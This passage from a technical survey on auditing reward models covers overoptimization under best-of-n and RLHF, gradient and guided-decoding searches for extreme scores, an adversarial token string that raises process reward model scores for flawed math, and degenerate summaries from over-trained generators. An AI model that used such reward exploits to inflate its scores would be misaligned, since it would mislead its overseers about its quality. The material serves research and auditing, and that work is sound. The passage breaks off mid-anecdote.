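The result is different if errors are usually small but occasionally enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is probably because one of them is huge rather than because both are fairly large.

In the same example, the error could instead follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed choice, scaled to keep its standard deviation at 0.5. The best of 1,000 answers would then typically score about 4. Answers with that score would have an average quality of 3.2 under normal errors but only about 2 under heavy-tailed errors, so about half the score would be error.

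With heavy-tailed errors, almost all of an extremely high score is error. About one answer in 35,000 reaches a score of 10, and the average quality of these answers is only about 0.4. An auditor would find such a winner on roughly one prompt in 35 at n = 1,000, and on about one in four at n = 10,000. With normal errors, a score of 10 would imply a quality of 8, but no one would ever see such a score. A few winners that score far above everything else in their pools are therefore a warning sign, and an auditor should read them first.

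*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that if error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of answers that score above a threshold falls back to the average of all answers as the threshold rises. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If the error instead has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality rises without limit. Gui and colleagues add a middle case in which quality has an upper limit and errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tail is exactly exponential, and average quality rises to a plateau.

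Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores of two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. One of them, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. These scores looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy upper tail. They were skewed to the left, so the worst answers were further from the average than the best ones. Christian and colleagues found the opposite for single tokens. Scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove it, and Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors in real reward models are independent of quality.

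Light tails are much less reassuring when errors depend on answer quality. Gui and colleagues show that if errors are normally distributed but larger for bad answers than for good ones, best-of-n can do worse than picking at random. The bad answers get the most extreme scores, so with enough samples one of them scores highest. In one simulated case of this kind, the reward model still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

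Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when this happens. Suppose the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers have a lower mean μ_w but a larger standard deviation σ_w. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at about

n = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

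If right answers lead by 1 point on average and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, the crossover is at about 260 answers. The formula is a rough approximation, but it shows why a reward model can do well in ordinary comparisons, which depend mostly on the averages, and badly at large n, where the extreme scores depend mostly on the spread.

### The experiment with a gold reward model

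The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, the InstructGPT reward model with six billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, which had between three million and three billion parameters. They then selected answers with high proxy scores, or trained a model to produce them, and tracked the gold score.

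The gold score first rose and then fell, as OpenAI had already seen with summarization models that it trained too far against a reward model. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

where the score starts at zero and α and β depend on the proxy model and the method. α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the decline sets in. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

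Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, the second point has four times the KL divergence of the first. If quality peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 answers, it returns to its starting level at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers. It is therefore fairly hard to go far past the peak with best-of-n, since each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

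A KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and its quality began to fall at a higher KL. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by proxy score instead, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so developers could optimize against them further. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

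If the proxy model's error were independent and normally distributed, quality would always rise with the score, so such error cannot explain the fall in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to selection favoring answers unlike the texts the proxy model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. Their setup cannot detect flaws in the gold model, including differences between what it rewards and what people want.

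Developers take these curves as a reason to stop before the peak, but an auditor looking for flaws has a reason to go past it, because the proxy model's mistakes increasingly determine which answers score highest there.

### Newer evidence on best-of-n

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts.

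By that rule, 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The theory also suggests that the useful n grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. In the experiments, the peak gold score followed the square root of the logarithm very closely. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation against 99.2%, so the data support very slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences.

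Real reward models do not all follow the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues described. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: quality can keep improving, improve and then fall, fall and then improve, or fall from the start. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a rise and fall on grade-school math problems, but the pattern disappeared after the researchers lowered the scores of answers unlike the training data.

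Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Under that condition, the top-scoring answer eventually becomes less likely to be right as more answers are sampled.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as good as the average answer. All six exceptions were in writing computer code. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, quality peaked when it chose the best of two answers and was about six percentage points lower when it chose the best of 32. With three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, any selection made the code worse. Thirty-two answers are too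 few to rule out a decline with larger samples on the other tasks, but the code results show that an auditor sometimes needs very few samples to find one.

They also tested what predicts such failures. The usual measure, how often a reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one, did about as well as their measure of the top-scoring answers. The spread of the scores alone did worse than chance, which is a reason to be cautious about judging reward models by the shape of their scores. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, however, use that shape to decide how strongly to favor the top answer for each prompt, and report better results than with a fixed rule. But they work with scores between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many answers score near the maximum, whereas Kwa and colleagues use the term for rare, enormous errors.

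Best-of-n also avoids the worst outcome that Kwa and colleagues describe for training. If scores are heavy-tailed, a trained model could in principle reach an enormous average score with almost no KL divergence from the original model, by very occasionally producing a text with an extremely high score. Best-of-n cannot do this because it never makes a text more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the gain from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. The answers it selects may still be no better than average.

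### What sampling misses

Choosing only among sampled answers keeps the winners readable, but it also misses many texts. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that reliably finding the highest-scoring answer takes more than 1/p draws, where p is the answer's probability. In 1,000 draws, an answer with a probability of one in 1,000 does not appear 37% of the time, and one with a probability of one in 100,000 does not appear 99% of the time.

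Some high-scoring texts are too rare to find by sampling. Kwa and colleagues used a gradient-based search to find token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for ordinary answers, and its probability under the Llama model was about one in 10^582. Whether such a text matters for training depends on whether training could lead a model to it.

Sampling also can't show how the reward model scores a feature that all the answers share. Suppose a reward model adds 5 points for politeness, and the reference model is always polite. Every answer gets the same 5 points, so the ranking doesn't change. The top, bottom and random groups are all equally polite, and the auditor can't tell from them how the reward model would score a rude answer. The same is true of the language of the answers, their general format and any opinion that the reference model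 always expresses.

Sampling answers from several models helps, especially if one of them has had no chat training. An auditor can also ask the reference model for answers that are rude, very short or in another language. Because the model was asked for these answers, they show what the reward model favors but not how often the issue would come up in the reference model's ordinary output.

Among features that do vary, the ranking depends on how much each one varies as well as how strongly the reward model favors it. A feature that adds 3 points to the score but appears in only one answer in 10,000 will be missing from about nine in ten pools of 1,000 answers. Answers to almost every prompt differ in length, so even a mild preference for longer answers will show up in the top answers. Long top answers therefore don't show that length is the reward model's strongest preference.

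## Searching token by token with gradients or guided decoding

A token-by-token search builds or edits an answer, checking the reward score as it goes, so it can reach texts too rare to turn up in sampling. Gradient search starts from a complete string and repeatedly swaps tokens. Guided decoding writes an answer from left to right and uses the reward model to help choose each token.

### How a gradient search edits text

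The usual method is greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find strings that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. Christian and colleagues adapted it for reward model scores.

A network starts by looking up each token in a table, where every token has a row of numbers called its embedding. A lookup has no gradient. But, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain, the same step can be written as a multiplication, which does have one. Each token becomes a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else, and the network multiplies this list by the table. One backward pass then gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the answer:

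change in score ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g,

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the current token and its replacement, and g is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at that position. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for the current string.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the highest estimates, often 512 of them.
3. Create a batch of new strings, each with one randomly chosen position changed to a token from its shortlist.
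4. Score the whole batch with the reward model and keep the best string.

To find low-scoring answers, one reverses the sign. The number of tokens never changes, because the search only swaps them.

The gradient saves a great deal of computation. A 20-token answer in Gemma's vocabulary has about five million possible single-token swaps. At a thousand answers a second, scoring them all would take about 85 minutes per round, and a search needs hundreds of rounds.

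The estimate is much less reliable for text than for images because the search can only replace one token with another, whose embedding may be far away. The formula assumes that the score changes at a constant rate over that whole distance, so the search has to score the actual strings before accepting a swap.

Cardoso and colleagues measured how accurate the gradient estimates are in Gemma 2 2B, the kind of language model the small Gemma reward model was built from. They looked for text that strongly activates particular internal features, which are directions in the network's activity that ideally each stand for one concept. Among shortlisted tokens, those ranked highest by the estimates were hardly more likely to improve the text than those ranked lower, although the largest improvements clustered near the top. The estimates also undervalued some helpful punctuation and formatting tokens.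 The gradient is therefore accurate enough to narrow down the vocabulary, but not to identify the best token.

A search can also get stuck on a string that no single swap improves, even though changing two tokens together would. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important word made of two tokens. Replacing either one alone leaves a broken word, so the search never replaces both. The result therefore depends heavily on random choices made during the search. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text, the typical gap between the best and worst run was 20% of the highest activation found in a large collection of ordinary text. Starting from text written by a language model gave a better result than starting from random tokens 62% of the time.

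### Longer answers on one small reward model

Christian and colleagues ran their searches on the 2B Gemma reward model, for which they already had a complete ranking of one-token answers. For answers of two to five tokens, the original GCG tended to return to answers it had already tried, so they added changes from a later version of the algorithm. Most searches started from a row of x's. For longer answers, they dropped the words "in one word" from the prompt.

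| Prompt | Answer | Highest score | Lowest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" | One token (exhaustive) | 4.56 | −9.63 | 14.2 |
| The same | Two or three tokens | 9.45 | −12.59 | 22.0 |
| "What is the best thing ever?" | Longer strings | 9.68 | −16.97 | 26.6 |

The longer strings answer a different prompt, so their scores may include a different constant, and it is safer to compare the range between the highest and lowest scores than the scores themselves. This range nearly doubles from one token to the longer strings, and most of the later growth appears to come from the lowest scores falling further.

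The highest-scoring short answers suggest that adding asterisks to a word can greatly raise its score, which the one-token search could not show. "LOVE" alone scores 4.56, but with a pair of asterisks on either side it scores 9.05. In Markdown, a formatting language that chatbots often use, double asterisks make text bold. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 4.5 points predicts that people would prefer the version with asterisks about 99 times in 100. People are unlikely to care that much about bold type. The reward model may have learned that good answers in its training data often contained bold text, or it may treat the asterisks as a sign that a reply is complete. The top answer, "LIFE", has asterisks only in front, so the results don't settle which marks matter. Scoring the same word with each mark added separately would be an easy way to find out.

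The longer high-scoring strings are warm, emphatic and ungrammatical. The best one praises "authentic Love" and ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Emoji are also common among high-scoring strings. Christian and colleagues say the poor grammar probably distinguishes the reward model from a chatbot trained on it. A chatbot starts out writing grammatically, and the KL penalty discourages it from moving away from that.

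For the "worst thing" prompt, the highest-scoring short answers were "regret" and "despair", again with asterisks, at 4.56 and 3.40. Longer answers scored higher by avoiding the question. One search started from a sentence saying that there is no objectively worst thing, which might have biased the result. But another started from a row of x's and also produced an evasive answer, which includes the words "Never measurable, debated" and scores 7.52. This agrees with the one-token results, in which noncommittal words scored well on both prompts. Christian and colleagues also note that top answers score lower for "worst" than for "best", and suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to negative sentiment even when the question calls for it. But a difference between the two prompts' constants could explain the gap equally well.

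The lowest-scoring strings are mostly code fragments, such as function names run together, rows of angle brackets and a control token that normally marks the start of a text. One search began with words the reward model scores highly, including "LOVE", "HOPE" and "bliss", and ended with code at −16.25. Low scores for code are reasonable here, because code is a terrible answer to the question. An auditor would learn more from an innocent, readable answer with a very low score, but the broken text crowds such answers out. The word "Jews" does appear, though, next to a code fragment in low-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" prompt, which fits the earlier evidence that this reward model penalizes any mention of certain groups.

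Christian and colleagues call this part of their work a proof of concept. They ran a handful of searches on one reward model and did not formally test whether their findings about framing or human preferences extend to longer answers. A gradient search is also not guaranteed to find the true maximum. There are vastly more possible longer strings than three-token strings, yet the best one found scores only 0.24 points higher. The reward model may not score any string much higher than that, or the search may have missed the strings that do.

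With other reward models, the highest possible scores may be much further above those of good answers. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports meaningless strings that average 33.6 on an eight-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers. A search guided only by the score does not select for readability.

### Adding a fluency penalty

In 2024, Thompson and colleagues added a cost for improbable text to GCG. They were studying the inside of a language model rather than a reward model, but the objective carries over directly:

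maximize f(t) − (λ/n) · Σ −log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens),

where f(t) is the quantity of interest (here, the reward score), n is the number of tokens and p is the probability that a language model gives each token. The sum divided by n is the average surprise per token. The cost described earlier in connection with RLHF was the total surprise, so the two values of λ differ by a factor of n. To match a KL weight of β = 0.1 in training, a search over 20-token answers would need λ = 2. The language model that measures fluency must also split text into the same tokens as the reward model, or the gradients cannot be combined.

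The method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), keeps a population of eight strings, one for each value of λ. In every round, it generates 32 variants of each string, each with one token changed. It then scores all 256 variants under each of the eight penalties and keeps the best one for each penalty. A change found under a weak penalty can therefore spread to the strings kept under stronger ones. Every 30 rounds, the method discards all but one string and rebuilds the population from it, which helps it escape local optima. A run of 300 rounds took about 200 seconds on a single graphics card.

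A run returns a trade-off curve instead of a single best text. In one experiment, Thompson and colleagues searched for 12-token texts that the language model Pythia-12B would continue with "grand". Perplexity, the usual measure of fluency, is e raised to the average surprise per token. Ordinary 12-token extracts have a perplexity of about 40, and a perplexity of 121 is one standard deviation above average when measured in average surprise per token.

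| End of the text | Perplexity | "grand" compared with its strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| "Northwinds ISD, speaks during the" | 47 | About a tenth as likely |
| "Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its" | 115 | 32 times as likely |
| "Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its" | 1,481 | 130 times as likely |

The second text refers to a retail center, so the expected continuation is presumably "grand opening". Most of the gain comes while the text is still passable. After that, a thirteenfold rise in perplexity increases the likelihood of "grand" relative to its rival only about fourfold. For a reward model, a curve like this would show how much of an extreme score readable answers can reach and how much requires gibberish. A curve that keeps climbing steeply at high perplexity would suggest that the model makes errors on text far from ordinary writing.

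The most detailed case is a neuron in Pythia that responds to phrases like "for example" and "i.e." The search showed that it also responds to the Spanish word "ejemplo" and to misspellings such as "exmaple" and "Exsample". Stacking several phrases, as in "ie for example", can raise its activation further, but such combinations are so rare that they might never turn up in ordinary text. At a typical level of fluency, the search also reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of text. It therefore revealed more about what the neuron responds to, and most of the triggers are easy to understand.

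The search can give very different results for the same neuron. Thompson and colleagues ran it 60 times from different random starting texts, and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among reasonably fluent texts. Many unrelated texts excite the neuron to activations below 5, and its link with examples becomes clear only above that level. A single run that reached only 2.4 would have revealed almost nothing about the neuron and might have led to a wrong description. An auditor of a reward model should therefore run a search many times and report the spread of the results. A failed run is very weak evidence that no high-scoring text exists.

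### Whether the penalty is worth its cost

Later researchers disagree about how useful the penalty is. Cardoso and colleagues added it to GCG at four strengths and found that stronger penalties led to lower activations. Three raters, including one of the researchers, then judged how clearly the resulting texts showed what 60 features respond to. A moderate penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. Even without a penalty, texts that activated a feature strongly were usually easier to interpret.

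*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) found results more favorable to EPO when it compared only texts within the range of fluency typical of human writing. EPO beat GCG on 92% of the features tested, because most of GCG's output was too garbled to qualify. Cardoso and colleagues set no such limit, and GCG reached a higher activation than EPO on 63% of features. The two results are compatible because EPO's fluency penalty lowers the highest activation a search can reach overall but raises the highest it can reach in readable text.

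There are two further reasons to use a fluency penalty with reward models. First, a reward score combines many influences, and a garbled top-scoring text may reveal none of them. This is less of a problem when searching for text that activates a feature, because a feature often corresponds to one word or pattern, which even a garbled text is likely to contain if it activates the feature strongly. Second, the penalty plays the role of the KL penalty in RLHF, which matters if the question is what a chatbot might learn to write.

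Average surprise is a fair but imperfect measure of fluency. In a small check by Graham and colleagues, it had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings. But very low values often mean that a text just repeats the same word, so a search that pushes surprise down too far will find repetitive text.

Graham and colleagues let other models rewrite several tokens at once so that the search can escape dead ends. In one version, GPT-4o periodically proposes new texts based on the current population. The other version keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with a random selection of others, and replaces the rest using a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. These versions improve moderately on plain EPO, beating it on 57% and 60% of features.

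Even a search that produces fluent text can satisfy the objective in an unintended way. In one task, a story described a politician's healthcare plan, and the goal was to change one sentence so that economists would find the plan "rash" instead of "sound". The researchers expected a sentence suggesting haste, but the search inserted "shingles", "fever" and "headache", which made "rash" likely as a medical term. A text that a reward model scores highly can mislead in the same way, because the score shows that the text works but further tests are needed to find out why.

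### A search on process reward models

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, applied a different gradient search to process reward models, which score reasoning step by step. They took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, and searched for one string of tokens that would raise all eight scores when added to the solutions. They then added the same string to eight solutions to problems from the 2025 competition.

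Their method makes the problem continuous. Each position holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the network receives the matching weighted average of embeddings. This mixture can change in small steps, like the pixels of an image. But a mixture of tokens is not a text, so the objective includes a penalty on its entropy,

−Σ p log p,

which is zero only when a single token has all the probability. The penalty grows a thousandfold over 1,000 steps and pushes each position toward one real token. Rounding then costs much less than it would at the end of an unrestricted search. Unlike a fluency penalty, it does nothing to make the tokens readable as a sentence.

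| Reward model | 2024 solutions, before | With 100 added tokens | 2025 solutions, before | With the same 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The smaller Skywork model's score is meant to estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, but adding 100 tokens raised it above 0.9 for flawed reasoning. The same tokens also worked on new problems, so they exploit something general in the reward model rather than a quirk of the eight solutions. Adding more tokens had a larger effect, with the average score on new problems rising by 0.03 with one token and by 0.22 with 50.

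The winning tokens were typically formatting marks and mathematical connectors such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the reward model responds to the look of mathematical writing more than to its logic. The tokens support this, but a string of 100 tokens contains much besides connectors. One could test the idea by adding an ordinary sentence full of connectors to a flawed solution and checking whether the score rises.

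The search raised the larger Skywork model's score only slightly and lowered the Qwen model's score, although it was designed to raise both. The Qwen model is trained to find the first wrong step, so its score for a solution is the lowest score of any step. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that raising one step's score lowers another's. They also had to insert the tokens between the question and the solution, since tokens placed after the first error would have no influence. Inserting a single token lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.36, so almost any interruption may reduce it.

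The search may also have failed. For a single added token, scoring every token in the vocabulary would show whether it did. A more direct reason for doubt is that a language model Tiwari and colleagues later trained against the same Qwen model reached a near-perfect score within 100 training steps. The tasks differ, since that language model could write whole solutions instead of adding tokens to flawed ones, but a reward model that resists one kind of search can still be vulnerable to another. With only eight solutions in each set, the small changes for the two larger models could also be chance. The jump from 0.31 to 0.92 is much harder to attribute to chance.

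### Guided decoding

A token-by-token search can work without gradients. Cardoso and colleagues compared methods on 486 features. A search that only extended a text, using tokens with high probability under the language model, beat GCG on 44% of them. Their own method, ADAPT, starts with a search of this kind, then switches to a mixture of gradient-based and language-model swaps, and it beat GCG on 70%.

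Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used the same idea to find answers that a reward model misjudges. At each position, a language model proposes its five most likely next tokens. The reward model scores the answer so far with each of the five added, and the method favors tokens that move the score in the wrong direction while remaining likely. (The printed formula for low-scoring answers has the sign of the likelihood term reversed, but the published code favors likely tokens, as intended.)

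To find good answers with low scores, Pathmanathan and Huang start with a language model trained to give answers that people prefer and steer it toward low scores. To find bad answers with high scores, they start with a language model trained on the same preferences reversed and steer it toward high scores. The choice of language model is meant to determine whether an answer is good or bad, so that a mismatched score is the reward model's error. They count an example as a failure if a good answer scores below the rejected answer in the original data, or if a bad answer scores above the chosen one.

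This method searches a far larger set of answers than best-of-n. Five options at each of 100 positions allow about 10^70 different answers, and the method scores only 500 partial ones. Unlike GCG, it cannot go back and change an early token. It also relies on scores for unfinished answers, which most reward models were not trained on. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that using these scores is theoretically imperfect, but cite earlier evidence that it works in practice.

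The researchers tested the method on reward models built from Mistral 7B and trained on two public datasets of safety preferences, with 512 test examples from each. Guided decoding was better at finding good answers with low scores than random edits or rewriting by a language model told which qualities to change. For bad answers with high scores, the simpler methods also worked, and guided decoding covered fewer cases. Considering ten or more tokens at each position uncovered more of these failures but made the answers less readable, so the researchers kept the limit at five.

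In one example, the question is what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. In the original data, the chosen answer suggests glitter or confetti and scores 3.23. The rejected answer suggests dirt or cat litter, along with crushed vitamins that might cause an allergic reaction, and scores 0.73. Guided decoding produced a long, misspelled refusal that scores −3.56. The reward model therefore predicts that people would prefer the rejected answer to the refusal by about 73 to 1.

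Whether this is a mistake depends on what counts as a good answer. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check the answers mainly for harmfulness, and a refusal is harmless. But many people would find a rambling refusal a poor reply to a question about a prank. The case against the reward model would be stronger if a short, well-written refusal also scored below the cat litter answer.

In an example in the other direction, about stealing personal data, guided decoding produced harmful advice full of misspellings. It scores 6.03, while the chosen answer in the original data scores 3.38. That chosen answer also gives harmful advice, so the high score may partly reflect what the reward model was taught. The misspelled version's lead of 2.7 points, or odds of about 14 to 1, is more surprising.

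Misspellings appear in both very low-scoring and very high-scoring answers. The search itself may cause them, because choosing a less likely word fragment often produces a misspelled word. Correcting the spelling and rescoring the answers would show whether the errors affect the score or just accompany something else that does. Pathmanathan and Huang say that their method finds failures without explaining them.

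The failures were still useful for training. Pathmanathan and Huang applied the method to the 5% of training pairs that were easiest for the reward model, which they expected to have the most influence, and added the corrected examples to the data. One dataset of 42,537 pairs gained about 4,250 this way. Reward models retrained on the larger sets were on average more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling, though slightly less robust to capital letters. Their accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

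## Training a generator to seek extreme scores

Reinforcement learning trains a language model over many scored attempts until it writes high-scoring answers by default, without the new search that guided decoding runs for every answer. Developers produce such a generator whenever they carry out RLHF, and reading its output is another way to find extreme texts. Because a single network answers thousands of prompts, its output tends to show patterns that raise the score on most of them, whereas the searches described so far find one text at a time.

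### How reinforcement learning searches

The generator starts as a copy of the reference model. In each round, it writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm then adjusts the generator so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares each answer with the others to the same prompt:

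advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, their advantages are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Training pushes hardest toward the fourth answer and leaves the third about as likely as before. The algorithm needs only the scores, not the reward model's gradients.

Small shifts compound over many rounds of training. If each round multiplies the odds of some quirk by 1.5, a quirk that begins in one answer in 1,000 appears in about half of all answers after 17 rounds. Best-of-n doesn't compound this way, because it always draws from the same model. A trained generator can therefore produce texts that the reference model would almost never write. But because training changes the generator gradually, it may never find a high-scoring text if the intermediate texts score badly.

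Most training also includes the KL penalty described earlier, with weight β. For each answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the generator to its probability under the reference model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI study of RLHF for text, used a β of 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. One extra point of score offsets the penalty for moving 10 nats away from the reference model when β is 0.1, and about 33 nats when β is 0.03.

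The penalty also favors variety, unlike a plain fluency penalty. Suppose many answers score equally well, and each has a probability of e^(−30) under the reference model. A generator that always writes the same answer is penalized for 30 nats, while one that spreads its probability evenly over e^20 of these answers is penalized for only 10. The generator is therefore more likely to produce a family of high-scoring texts than a single one, which makes it easier to see what they have in common.

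Ziegler and colleagues also tried training without the penalty. They trained the generator to continue excerpts from books, using a classifier that estimates whether a product review is positive as a stand-in for a reward model. The generator continued unrelated excerpts with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The average score was about 8, which corresponds to an estimated 99.97% chance of a positive review. A bonus for varied output did not make the text readable.

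Even without a penalty, training may not find the highest possible score. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* describes two GRPO runs against the same reward model, with a fixed scrambling of tokens between the generator and the reward model. One run reached an average of 33.6 and the other 43.8, so the first stopped at least 10 points short of the maximum. Training can also fall short of the best result for a given KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues estimated this by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting them by e^(r/β). After two million training attempts, their generator scored well below the estimate, although longer training closed most of the gap.

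A trained generator is thus a better guide to what RLHF would produce than to the reward model's true extremes. It is most informative when the auditor uses the same starting model, prompts and penalty as the developers. Even then, results can vary with the random seed. In the 2019 study, runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so the researchers adjusted β during training, raising it slightly when the divergence was above a chosen target and lowering it when below. An auditor can do the same at several targets and read samples from each to see which habits appear first and which appear only far from the reference model.

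### Summaries trained too far

The following year, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, many of them requests for advice. To find out how far they could trust a reward model, they trained a series of generators against it with weaker and weaker KL penalties. People then compared the generators' summaries with ones written by the posts' authors.

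People liked the summaries more after light training. With further training their preference fell, even though the reward model predicted that it would keep rising. Eventually, people tended to prefer the summaries with lower scores. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall using a gold reward model in place of people. The human judgments from 2020 show that the fall is not just a quirk of the gold model.

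The most extreme generator whose output Stiennon and colleagues published had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the original model. Over a summary of about 50 tokens, that is five nats per token, so each token the generator wrote was typically about 150 times as likely under the generator as under the original model. Best-of-n would need about 10^109 samples to reach the same divergence.

The eight published samples are nearly the same text with different details filled in. One, about a broken fridge, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It then says this is "negatively effecting lease both financially and relationally thoght wise", insults the landlord's behavior and ends "now please pls halp".

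| Feature | Samples containing it (of 8) |
|---|---|
| "despite", then three question marks | 8 |
| "negatively effecting" | 8 |
| "thoghtwise" or "thoght wise" | 8 |
| "dumbass" | 8 |
| A plea containing "pls" at the end | 8 |
| "stubbornly" | 6 |
| A compromise that someone has tried or offered | 6 |
| "postponees" | 4 |

Stiennon and colleagues describe the samples as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but say they still reflect the rough gist of the posts. The template has slots for a person, a problem, an attempted solution, the consequences and a request for help, all of which a good summary of such a post might include. A plausible explanation is that the reward model had learned to raise the score for each of these items, whether or not the post supported it. In the reference summary of the fridge post, for example, the poster mentions "numerous discussions" but no compromise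 offer.

The misspellings are harder to interpret. A reward model scores the whole summary, so training gives every token in a high-scoring summary some of the credit. "Thoghtwise" may raise the score, or it may have appeared early in summaries that scored well for other reasons and persisted because a weak KL penalty did little to remove it. Rescoring the summaries with the spelling corrected would help distinguish these explanations, as it would for the misspelled answers from guided decoding. The samples also come from one generator trained against one early reward model, so a second run could have produced a different template.

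Ordinary tests of the project's later reward models would have given little warning of such output. For example, when the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the smaller reward model scored the original higher 93% of the time and the larger one 97%. A reward model can detect such swaps in normal prose and may still give high scores to text very unlike it.

Sometimes a generator's odd habit reflects the raters' choices. Ziegler and colleagues also trained summarizers that ended up copying whole sentences, which made up 71% of the sentences in summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in summaries of news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, so the reward model had predicted their choices well. The researchers had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but had not told them to penalize copying, and they suspect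 that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. An auditor could not have told from the copied sentences alone whether the reward model or the raters were responsible.

### An accidental search for the lowest score

The same 2019 project accidentally produced the best-known search for low-scoring text. In one task, a language model continued an excerpt from a book, and raters picked the most positive and happy of four continuations. Under their instructions, sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text counted as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive.

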